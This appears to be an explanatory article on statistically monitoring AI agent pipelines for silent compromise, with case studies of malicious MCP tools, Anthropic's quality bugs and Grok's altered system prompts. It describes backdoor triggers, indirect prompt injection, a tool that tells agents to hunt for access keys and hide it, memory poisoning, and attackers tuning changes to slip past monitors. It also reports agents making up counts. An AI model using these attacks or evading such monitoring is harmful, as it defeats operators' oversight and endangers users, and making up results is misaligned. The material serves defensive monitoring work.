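# Statistical monitoring of deployed AI agent pipelines for silent compromise

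## What an agent pipeline is and what silent compromise means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, to complete a task for a user. An agent pipeline is the language model together with its instructions, filters, tools and memory, and the code that connects them. A session is one run of the agent on one task, from request to final answer.

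A silent compromise is a harmful change to some part of the pipeline that causes no error or visible failure. Users still get normal-looking answers, and the usual health checks still pass. An attacker or a bad update can cause such a change. Operators can use statistical monitoring to look for it indirectly. They record a few numbers about the pipeline at regular intervals, learn how those numbers normally vary, and investigate when they start to vary differently. The methods come from industrial manufacturing, and hospitals have long used them to track the quality of care. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes using them on medical AI systems.

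### The parts of a pipeline

An online shop might have a customer-support agent that handles 5,000 sessions a day. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. Its filter normally blocks 2% of sessions, about 100 a day, mostly for abusive messages, requests for other customers' data and attempted refund fraud.

A session in this shop follows the cycle that *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes for agents in general. The agent makes a plan, selects a tool, runs it and updates its stored state, then repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses. For example, when a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the agent looks up the order, checks the parcel's status with the courier, calls the refund tool and writes a reply.

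Researchers divide agent pipelines into components in different ways. Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists six, including a planning module and an interface to other agents. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) lists five, including guardrails (filters). For monitoring, it helps to divide the pipeline into parts that someone could alter separately, because each alteration affects some measurements but not others.

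The model writes the text and chooses the actions. Replacing it with a different version tends to change many things at once, such as reply length, tool choice and refusal rate. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, changes far less. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker creates one by mixing ordinary training examples, which preserve normal behaviour, with triggered examples, which teach the malicious response. Sessions without the trigger then look as they did before, so if only the attacker knows the trigger phrase and uses it once a day, the shop's other 4,999 sessions show no sign of the backdoor.

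Instructions are the text that the operator places before every conversation, so changing one sentence affects every later session. For example, a new line telling the agent to grant a refund to anyone who mentions a lawyer would increase the number of refunds without any change to the model, the tools or the filter. An integrity check on the model's files would not detect the new line.

A filter is a classifier or a second model that blocks or passes the agent's inputs, outputs or actions. If the shop's filter stops working altogether, ordinary customers notice no difference, because the filter would have passed 98% of sessions anyway. The 100 or so sessions a day that it used to block now go through, and anyone who counts blocks can easily see the count drop to zero. If an attacker disables the filter only for one kind of request that accounts for three blocks a day, the count drops by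 just three, which is much harder to notice.

A malicious tool can do damage without changing the model's text. According to *MalTool* (2026), a tool typically has no access to the user's request unless the agent passes it on, but it inherits the agent's other privileges, including access to files, memory and login credentials. A poisoned order-lookup tool could return the correct delivery status while copying the shop's credentials to an outside server. The session's transcript would match that of a healthy session, and the evidence would be in network traffic or the tool's running time. Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's output, which returns to the model as context. In this attack, known as indirect prompt injection, the instructions can redirect the agent and so change its own actions.

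Memory holds what the agent keeps between steps and sessions. An attacker can plant an entry in one session and exploit it in another weeks later. Chu explains that this is hard to catch because the planting looks like a normal write, the exploitation looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. For example, a false note that a certain customer has standing approval for refunds affects only the sessions that retrieve it.

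The connecting code passes data between the other parts, and much of what goes wrong there is accidental. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. Mismatched data formats were the root cause of 28.0% of them, and changes in outside software packages that the projects relied on caused another 21.9%. Somebody noticed and reported these faults, so the shares may differ among faults that stay hidden. Connecting code is also awkward to monitor because it often writes the logs. The shop's count of blocks falls to about 50 a day if a new release sends half of all sessions around the filter. It falls by the same amount if the release only fails to log half of the blocks, which leaves customers as safe as before.

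Chu states a general formal result based on this separation of parts. If a defence reads data from only one layer of the system, and an attack places its payload only in another layer, the defence adds nothing to the chance of catching the attack. The proof is short because the assumptions already imply that the payload changes nothing the defence reads. Real attacks are seldom so well contained. A false memory entry must eventually alter some answer or action to do harm, and a count of refunds may register that effect even though it contains no information about memory. The result therefore holds more firmly for payloads than for their consequences, and statistical monitoring mostly measures consequences. Even so, a single signal will not cover the whole pipeline. The count of blocks, for instance, would not change if a tool were stealing credentials.

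### Signals, baselines and alarms

A signal is a number that the operator computes from the pipeline at regular intervals and watches for change, such as the shop's daily count of blocked sessions. Even if a healthy pipeline blocks 100 sessions a day on average, the count will vary. Customers ask different things, and an AI system can respond differently to the same input, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If the sessions are independent, the count will fall between about 80 and 120 on nineteen days out of twenty. Chance could therefore easily explain a count of 91, but is very unlikely to explain a count of 40.

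Quality engineers call the ordinary scatter common-cause variation. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change in the system itself. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with software that predicts a patient's blood pressure. Its maker might specify that predictions fall within 5 millimetres of mercury of the true value 95% of the time. Errors that fit this specification are common-cause variation. If the errors grow after the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the increase is special-cause variation.

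To tell the two kinds of variation apart, the operator needs a baseline, a record of the signal's normal behaviour. A control chart plots the signal over time against limits set from the baseline, and a value outside the limits sets off an alarm. (Other charts add up small deviations over many days.) An alarm suggests that the signal no longer varies as it did, but it may be false, and it does not identify the cause.

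A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. Some are unavoidable because chance occasionally produces an extreme value. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives an average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm, of about 370 for a standard chart of a stable, normally distributed signal. The shop would therefore investigate a false alarm about once a year with one count a day, or about every fifteen days with one count an hour and the same kind of limits.

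An alarm can also come too late. The change point is when the signal's distribution changes, and the detection delay is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. Wider limits produce fewer false alarms but longer delays. No choice of limits avoids this tradeoff, although for a given kind of change, some charts have shorter delays than others at the same false alarm rate.

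Much of this is still unsettled in practice for AI systems. Rao and colleagues held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed 87 papers, and they list setting baselines and thresholds as a gap and detecting drift as a barrier. Drift is any change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour, harmful or not. They place both problems under "functionality", whether the system still works as intended, and treat security as a separate category. A silent compromise belongs to both categories, because it is a security incident but often the only early evidence is a change in some measure of ordinary functioning.

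### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the shop's count of blocks falls from about 100 a day to about 60 and stays there. Chance does not explain a lasting drop of that size, so something has changed. At least four different events would produce the same drop.

The customers may have changed. Perhaps a group of fraudsters has moved on to another shop, so fewer bad requests arrive, but the pipeline treats each request as it did before. Feng and colleagues distinguish a change in a system's inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and a change in users affects only the inputs. If the shop sent last month's requests through the pipeline again, the pipeline would block roughly as many as it did last month.

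Or the shop may have made a legitimate update, such as a new version of the filter that no longer blocks harmless messages with swear words in them. The same old requests would then produce fewer blocks, but the release log should show why. Feng and colleagues recommend that monitoring teams keep track of planned changes so that they can expect the shift. A matching log entry is only partly reassuring, because in the taxonomy of Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an attack on a supplier persists through the update channel, so a malicious change can arrive documented as a routine update. Some legitimate changes have no release date. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, observe that agents drift naturally as they interact with each other, and argue that this makes fixed baselines useless for groups of agents.

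Another candidate is an accidental fault. For example, somebody renames a data field, and the filter then receives a blank message in 40% of sessions. It passes every blank message without an error because blank messages are valid input. Faults of this general kind are not rare. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents within about eight weeks in one personal-assistant system.

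Finally, an attacker with access to the filter's settings may have made it pass certain refund requests. This can have the same effect on the count as the renamed field. But an accidental fault can be any size, whereas an attacker has reasons to keep the disturbance small. In the attack scenarios in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), an explicit goal is for the user to keep receiving the expected response, with no visible sign of compromise. An attacker who knows that the shop counts blocks can aim for a drop to 95 rather than 60.

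The harmful fault and the deliberate attack both count as silent compromise, since the fraudulent refunds go out either way and the operator usually learns the cause only later. The chart only raises the alarm. People then have to look for the cause by comparing the date of the change with the release log, checking whether the mix of requests has shifted, and inspecting the parts one by one. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists the prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy as places where drift may occur.

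### Judging a session and judging the stream

Most security tools for agents check one session at a time for bad behavior, while control charts monitor the stream of sessions to detect changes in the process that produces them. Xie distinguishes between asking "Is this answer good?" and "Has the system's behavior changed?"

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied the judging of single sessions. In their setting a detector scores the record of each finished session once, and an alert sends that session to a human analyst. How useful the alerts are depends heavily on prevalence, the share of sessions that are truly compromised. The measure of usefulness is precision, the share of alarms that are true. One of their detectors looked respectable on synthetic test data: given one hijacked and one legitimate session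 at random, it scored the hijacked one higher about 88% of the time. Yet with a prevalence of 2%, its precision was only 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one, because legitimate sessions so heavily outnumbered hijacked ones. (That 2% has nothing to do with the 2% of sessions that the shop's filter blocks. A blocked session is usually one in which the pipeline worked properly.)

An operator who charts the shop's daily blocks makes one judgment a day instead of 5,000, one for each session, and that judgment can be right even if nobody knows which sessions were bad. The chart helps most with changes that are slight in each session but common to many. It is nearly useless against a single hijacked session that empties one customer's account, because that session changes the day's count by at most one. An operator worried about both kinds of harm has to judge individual sessions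 as well as the daily count.

Which approach can work depends largely on how long an attack lasts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that instructions injected through a prompt persist for a session, while poisoned memory, a poisoned search index or a corrupted update channel can keep doing harm in later sessions. Feng and colleagues write that an isolated error can be treated as an outlier, but detecting a lasting shift typically takes a stream of observations. Chu thinks that detecting the slowest changes, in which harmful behaviour builds up without any single triggering event, requires comparing hundreds of sessions. The shop gathers that many in a couple of hours, but a company whose internal agent runs ten times a day would need a month or more.

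## How silent changes in real systems came to light

In 2025 and 2026, several AI products and tools changed for the worse without producing an error message, some because of attacks and others because of mistakes. Their makers or outside researchers later published dates and details. The mistakes show how long a company can take to notice a change that nobody is trying to hide, but they provide little evidence about skilled attackers, who would try to avoid notice.

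### An email tool that copied every message

In September 2025 someone published postmark-mcp on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. The tool let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The publisher had copied Postmark's code and used its name without Postmark's involvement. The early versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every outgoing email.

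Agents that used the tool wrote the same emails as before, called the same tool and got back the same success message. Koi, the security company that found the extra line, points out that the agent had no way to detect the copying. In the online shop, the daily count of blocks would not have changed.

Koi sells software that scans packages for suspicious changes between versions, and this software flagged version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp. The Hacker News, a security news site, dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. The number of victims is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the tool and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day between them, basing this on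 download figures and assumptions about use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total.

The operator could have seen the change at once in their own email log, because an email to one customer would have had two recipients. The operator already knows how many recipients each email should have. A learned baseline would have been much less useful because, according to the dates in The Hacker News, the clean versions were available for only about two days before the malicious one. Anyone who installed the tool after 17 September would have built their baseline from a tool that was already stealing email.

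### A tool that changed after three calls

A campaign in August 2026 used a tool designed to behave well at first. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report from Pillar Security, describes an MCP server called productivity-suite that offered to format and summarise text. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, changed the tool descriptions it sent to the agent. The new descriptions contained instructions to look for passwords and access keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user. An agent reads tool descriptions as part of its context, so the server could in effect rewrite the agent's instructions after the operator had approved the tool.

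The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. One account sent 23 of them to unrelated projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. When Pillar reviewed them, maintainers had closed 19 and accepted none. Pillar published its report two days after the pull requests and named no victims, so the case shows how such an attack works but not how long it would last in a real pipeline.

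Fogel recommends storing a fingerprint of the tool descriptions at approval and comparing it with the fingerprints of later versions. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The comparison has to take place in the agent's real sessions, because a separate checker that opens a new connection each day and makes one or two calls would always get the harmless descriptions. An operator could also count how often the agent opens files that contain access keys, which should be zero for an agent that only formats text.

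### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic accidentally degraded some of its Claude models in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three bugs. One was a routing bug that began on 5 August, when it sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers made the problem worse on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users fared much worse than others. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

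Two more bugs arrived with updates on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted stray characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The other affected the step that picks the next token (a word or piece of a word), sometimes excluding the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking this bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause.

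Users began to complain about the decline in early August, before Anthropic had noticed it, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, thirty days after the bug began. Willison (2025) remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, so operators have some reason to discount them.

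Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. The company runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries updates on a small group first. It says that tests missed mistakes because Claude often recovers from isolated ones, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy controls made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

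The problem would also have been hidden in an overall measure of quality because it affected such a small share of requests. Suppose that 10% of the shop's 5,000 daily sessions normally contain a mistake, and that misrouting raises this to 30% in the sessions it affects. Misrouting 0.8% of sessions then adds 8 mistakes to a daily count of about 500, which already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 21. Misrouting 16% for a whole day would add 160 mistakes, an increase that would be visible on almost any chart.

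More specific counts would have changed sooner. The share of short requests reaching the long-input servers rose to 0.8% as soon as the routing bug began, and a count of English answers containing Thai or Chinese characters would probably have risen on 25 August. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Such counts are easier to think of once the faults are known. No similarly simple count is obvious for the token-selection bug, since the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

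### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code declined again in the spring of 2026, although this time the servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It wanted to shorten delays, and it told users about the change. It restored the higher setting on 7 April after they objected.
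- On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. It removed the instruction four days later.

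A single chart of overall quality would have been hard to interpret. The lower effort and the reasoning bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three problems was present between 10 and 16 April. The lower effort affected people who kept the default setting, and the reasoning bug affected only those who returned to an idle session. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

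Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug, which had also passed code reviews and automated tests. The word limit had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of testing, and Anthropic discovered its effect only after running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that executives at first attributed the complaints to intentional changes the company had announced. Anthropic says users' feedback and reproducible examples allowed it to find the faults.

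One user's logs suggest what a behavioural signal might have shown. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) used Claude to analyse 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions. The agent read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

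These figures do not show that a chart would have given a useful warning. The weekly ratio of reads to edits was 21.8, 6.3 and 5.2 in the first three weeks. A baseline from those weeks has a mean of 11.1 and a standard deviation of 9.3, so the usual lower limit, three standard deviations below the mean, would be negative, and the ratio could never have crossed it. The user also went from running a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more in early March, which may itself have changed the agent's behaviour. The decline began in mid-February, before the earliest of the three changes that Anthropic later named.

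Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, disputed the analysis's link between the decline and an update that removed the model's reasoning from the logs, saying the update changed only what users could see. Cherny also mentioned a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to think, which fits the timing of the decline better. In a separate reply about five sessions a user had submitted, Cherny noted that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. The share of turns without reasoning might therefore be worth charting, though five sessions are very weak evidence.

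The reasoning bug probably showed more clearly in the system's running costs. Anthropic believes that the bug caused requests to miss the cache, which stores already processed text to make repeated requests cheaper, and that users reached their usage limits sooner as a result. A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions should have shown a rise soon after 26 March, even if the quality of the answers varied too much to judge.

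Anthropic had caught an earlier fault in Claude Code much faster. Thariq, another member of the team, wrote that the company introduced it on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The post was in an online discussion about a public tracker that seemed to test Claude Code on 50 coding tasks once a day. In the same discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, warned that scores on so few tasks could swing widely by chance and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. If the agent solves about half of 50 tasks, the standard deviation of the daily score is about 7 percentage points, so a three-point decline would be very hard to see.

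### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok's instructions, also called its system prompt, went wrong at least three times in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that in February an employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The employee had not asked for approval. Users could read the prompt, and several of them spotted the line. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that the company removed it immediately once people had pointed it out.

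On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. xAI did not name the person responsible or explain the motive, so it is unclear whether the change was malicious. The company promised extra checks and a 24-hour monitoring team.

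Less than two months later, an accident caused another failure. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had reactivated obsolete instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company took the chatbot offline. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked the company about the checks it had promised in May.

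The May and July failures were silent only in that the software reported no error. Anyone on X could see the replies. An hourly count of replies that mentioned South Africa would have jumped in May. The line added in February would have been much harder to detect this way because it concerned a narrow set of questions. In all three cases, a fingerprint of the prompt would have changed before Grok wrote any bad replies. For the July failure, xAI would have needed to fingerprint the full text that reached the model, because the obsolete instructions came from other code.

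### How long discovery took

People found the changes fastest when they could read the altered text or when the behaviour was outrageous. Modest declines in quality took weeks to confirm, even though thousands of users were affected and some were complaining. None of the companies credits a control chart or a change-point test with a discovery in its published account, so these incidents show where such methods might have helped but are not direct evidence that they work. The delays are probably also shorter than is typical, because the comparison excludes changes that nobody has discovered.

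| Incident | Part changed | Cause | What found it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Tool | Attack | Koi's scan of package versions | At most 9 days |
| productivity-suite, August 2026 | Tool descriptions | Attack | Pillar's researchers | About 2 days after the pull requests |
| Anthropic's routing bug, August 2025 | Connecting code | Accident | User complaints | About 3 weeks until an investigation, 30 days until a fix |
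| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | Model setting | Misjudged decision | User complaints | Complaints soon after release, 34 days until reversal |
| Claude Code's reasoning bug, March 2026 | Connecting code | Accident | Investigation after user complaints | At most 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limit, April 2026 | Instructions | Accident | Broader evaluations after user complaints | At most 4 days |
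| Grok, February 2025 | Instructions | Unapproved change by an employee | Users reading the prompt | Not published |
| Grok, May 2025 | Instructions | Unauthorised change, motive unknown | Conspicuous public replies | Within a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions, through other code | Accident | Conspicuous public replies | By the next morning, 16 hours until shutdown |

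## Choosing signals from ordinary traffic

To chart a pipeline, an operator has to reduce thousands of sessions to a few numbers. The general method, as Xie describes it, is to score each completed interaction for some property and then watch the sequence of scores. No single score suits every system, and the choice matters because a fault that barely affects overall quality can clearly change a narrower count, as Anthropic's routing bug did.

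Most candidate signals come from records that a pipeline already keeps. An ideal signal would take few resources to collect, stay stable when nothing is wrong and change when someone tampers with a particular part of the pipeline, but every candidate falls short on at least one of these criteria.

### Filters and refusals

The filter already makes a decision about every session, so counting its blocks takes almost no extra work. But a sale that brings in new customers can change the shop's daily block count, just as a disabled or bypassed filter can.

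The total number of blocks is a weak signal of narrow changes. For example, if the filter stops blocking one kind of fraudulent refund that it used to block an average of three times a day, a separate count for that kind falls to zero. If the blocks are independent, a zero occurs by chance on about one day in twenty, but three given days in a row are all zero only about once in 8,000 times. Splitting the count by reason is therefore worthwhile if the filter records a reason for each block.

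Many filters compute a score for each session and block sessions that score above a threshold. Storing the scores adds one number per session and helps explain a change in the block count. If someone raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the filter blocks fewer sessions but the scores don't change. If the filter starts receiving blank messages, many sessions get the same score. A change in customers or a new filter version can also shift the scores.

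The agent also refuses some requests that the filter passed. Counting refusals takes a list of typical phrases or a small classifier that reads each reply. A change in the refusal rate could mean that someone has replaced the model or removed a line from its instructions, but harmless retraining can also change the rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice. Training on entirely correct advice made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests, and Qwen3.5-9B 31 points fewer when its step-by-step reasoning was off. The test had only 35 harmful requests, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain. In ordinary traffic, where few requests call for a refusal, the same change would barely move the overall rate.

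### Tool calls

A log of tool calls records what the agent did rather than what it wrote, and counting the calls to each tool takes little computation. The counts could reveal altered instructions, a false memory entry or a wave of hijacked sessions, but they also change with what customers need. A courier strike, for example, would increase refund calls at the shop.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested how much a classifier can learn from such logs. The main dataset had 605 healthy sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, its output, or both. Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random attacked session above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A classifier given only the tool names, the length of each response and a code computed from the arguments reached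 0.640, while one that could use the text of the arguments and responses reached 0.917.

Most of these attacks changed the content but not the choice of tools. Even with the text, the classifier caught only 37% of the sessions in which the attacker had altered only an argument, for example by substituting one file path for another. The higher score may also overstate how well the classifier detects attacks, because all the attacks were on one model while the healthy sessions came from eight, so the classifier could have learned something about that model's style.

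A chart that pools thousands of sessions can detect weaker effects than Zavrak's classifier, but it can't detect an attack that leaves the tool names and their order unchanged. The shop therefore needs to record at least the arguments that determine where money and data go.

*DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting harmful changes in an agent's memory, compares actions in this more detailed way. A language model extracts the planned action from text and discards the agent's stated reasons. Fixed rules then check whether the tool, the arguments (including destinations) or the order of calls has changed. The shop could skip the extraction because its tool calls already have separate fields for the refund amount and the email address.

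Even a full log leaves gaps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing an agent's evidence, notes that a simple log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page. The shop can partly close this gap by comparing each recipient with the address on the customer's account. It also needs network records, because connections that a poisoned tool opens by itself do not appear in the agent's log.

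### Errors, length and cost

Errors and retries are easy to count, but most are not caused by a compromise. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, found that about 5% of requests to AI models fail in production, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of these failures. If each session at the shop makes four requests to the model, that would mean about 1,000 failures a day, almost 600 of them from capacity limits. Those would probably arrive in bursts when the supplier is busy, so the daily count would vary far more than a count of independent events. A rise in errors might mean that a tool's data format has changed or that a hijacked agent keeps trying actions it has no permission for. A flat error rate does little to rule out a silent compromise, which by definition causes no errors.

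Length, running time and cost also take almost no extra work to collect, because suppliers charge by the token and most servers log their timings. Many kinds of change affect them. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* notes that changing the model, the prompt or the retrieval system can alter delays, spending and failure rates without an obvious change in the code. A tool that secretly uploads files might also take longer to run.

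Kaplan found one particularly simple measure, the share of questions on which a model uses up its token limit before answering. The original Qwen model almost never did this. It did so at least once on 30% of the test questions after further training on correct advice, and on 40% after further training on harmful advice. The measure therefore clearly detected retraining but was of little use for telling whether the retraining was harmful.

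Reasoning length is a weaker guide to hijacking. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly ran the same agent from the point where it had just read a planted instruction. When one run obeyed and another resisted, the run that obeyed had the longer reasoning 63% of the time.

### Embeddings, judging models and complaints

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An operator can average the embeddings of a day's replies and measure how far the average has moved from the baseline. This takes little compute with a small embedding model. A shift could reveal that the pipeline is running on a different model or that the agent has begun to bring up an unrelated subject, as Grok did in May 2025. The average also moves for harmless reasons, such as customers starting to ask about Christmas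 deliveries. Changes that affect few replies are hard to detect. If 50 of the shop's 5,000 daily replies change, the average moves only a hundredth as far as those replies did.

A judging model reads each session and scores its quality or safety. It can assess things that are hard to count, such as whether a reply misled the customer. It requires an extra model call per session, so an operator can save money by judging only a sample. Kaplan found that the judge contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability in comparisons between models, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. If that holds for ordinary traffic, judging more sessions would improve precision more than using a better judge would.

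The judge can change too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), one version of Mistral-Small replaced another as a judge of research proposals. The new version gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. On a chart, the swap could look like a sudden change in the pipeline. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of items with human scores and having the judge rescore them. Changes in the pipeline don't affect these items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

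Keeping a judge accurate takes continuing human work. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people relabel about 300 items every week. The team adjusts the judge if its agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. At one minute per item, each rater would spend about five hours a week labelling.

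User complaints cost nothing to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are late and noisy, as Anthropic found in 2025. In a silent compromise, the people who benefit, such as customers who receive fraudulent refunds, also have no reason to complain. Xie mentions human corrections as another possible signal. At the shop, the number of refunds that staff later reverse would partly make up for the missing complaints, although that number depends on how many refunds they review.

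### A monitor trained on healthy sessions

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (August 2026) tested how much several of these records can detect together. The study covers 2,823 sessions, called "episodes" in the paper, from three agent frameworks and four language models. Of these, 770 used live agents with real tools. In many sessions, Dubey's software injected a fault at a known step.

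Dubey's monitor records three channels of data at each step of a session: an embedding of the step's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and facts about the action such as the tool, the running time and any error. A small neural network, trained only on healthy sessions, predicts the next step's values in each channel. A CUSUM for each channel adds up how far the prediction errors exceed those usual in healthy sessions, so several slightly surprising steps can cause an alarm even if none of them would alone. The alarm goes off when the largest of the three sums passes a threshold, which Dubey set from other healthy sessions.

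The separate sums matter because the basic version records 43 numbers per step, only four of which concern token uncertainty, and a single average would dilute a change in those four. In a simulation, using separate sums accounted for most of the monitor's advantage, and a different kind of network did even better with them. The whole process takes less than a millisecond per step.

Detection depended heavily on the type of failure, as the results from nine sets of sessions show:

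| Failure | What goes wrong | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats the same steps | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Tool cascade | Tool errors lead to further errors | 0.17 to 1.00 |
| Goal drift | The agent abruptly starts pursuing a different goal | 0.66 to 0.86 in four of the five sets that included it |
| Malformed data | A tool returns garbled data | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Wrong document | A search returns an irrelevant document | 0.00 to 0.20 |

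The monitor mostly detected compromises that changed the agent's behavior, but mostly missed those that changed only the data. This is a problem for the shop, because a poisoned order-lookup tool that returns a false delivery status changes only the data. Dubey later added measures that compare each tool result with the query and with earlier results, which raised detection of corrupted content from 0.28 to 0.59. These measures could not detect corruption that left the recorded text unchanged.

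All the monitors based on one-step surprise also missed gradual goal drift, since each step is easy to predict from the one before. CUSUM needed time to accumulate evidence. Compared with a simpler monitor that measures only how unusual the latest changes are, its detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps followed the fault, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did.

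The uncertainty channel was unnecessary with real agents. Removing it from the four sets that included it changed the AUROC by 0.000 and the detection rate by 0.002. An operator whose supplier does not reveal token probabilities therefore loses almost no detection performance, at least with this method.

Dubey calibrated a monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and types of fault. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy sessions. Recalibrating it on Llama raised the AUROC to 0.885. An operator would therefore need a new baseline after each change of model. A jump in the share of sessions that set off alarms would also be a strong sign that a supplier had swapped the model without notice.

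Dubey also tested a judging model, gemini-2.5-flash, on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of the failures and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the healthy cases, much worse than the 90% and 2% Dubey had assumed in an earlier calculation. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of corrupted context, while the monitor caught all of the corrupted-context cases in the same set. Using both would therefore cover more failures than improving either one.

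These rates come mostly from injected faults, so they are a poor guide to what an adversary could do. Faults such as a garbled tool result aren't designed to keep the agent's next steps predictable, whereas an attacker can try alterations until one goes undetected. Even natural failures were harder to detect than injected ones. Of 30 sessions without injected faults, 11 failed, including three in which the agent made up a count. The monitor caught one of those three, and it ranked failed sessions no higher than healthy ones. Dubey ran these sessions at a setting that made the model's output more random than usual, which raised the false alarm rate.

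### Deterministic checks

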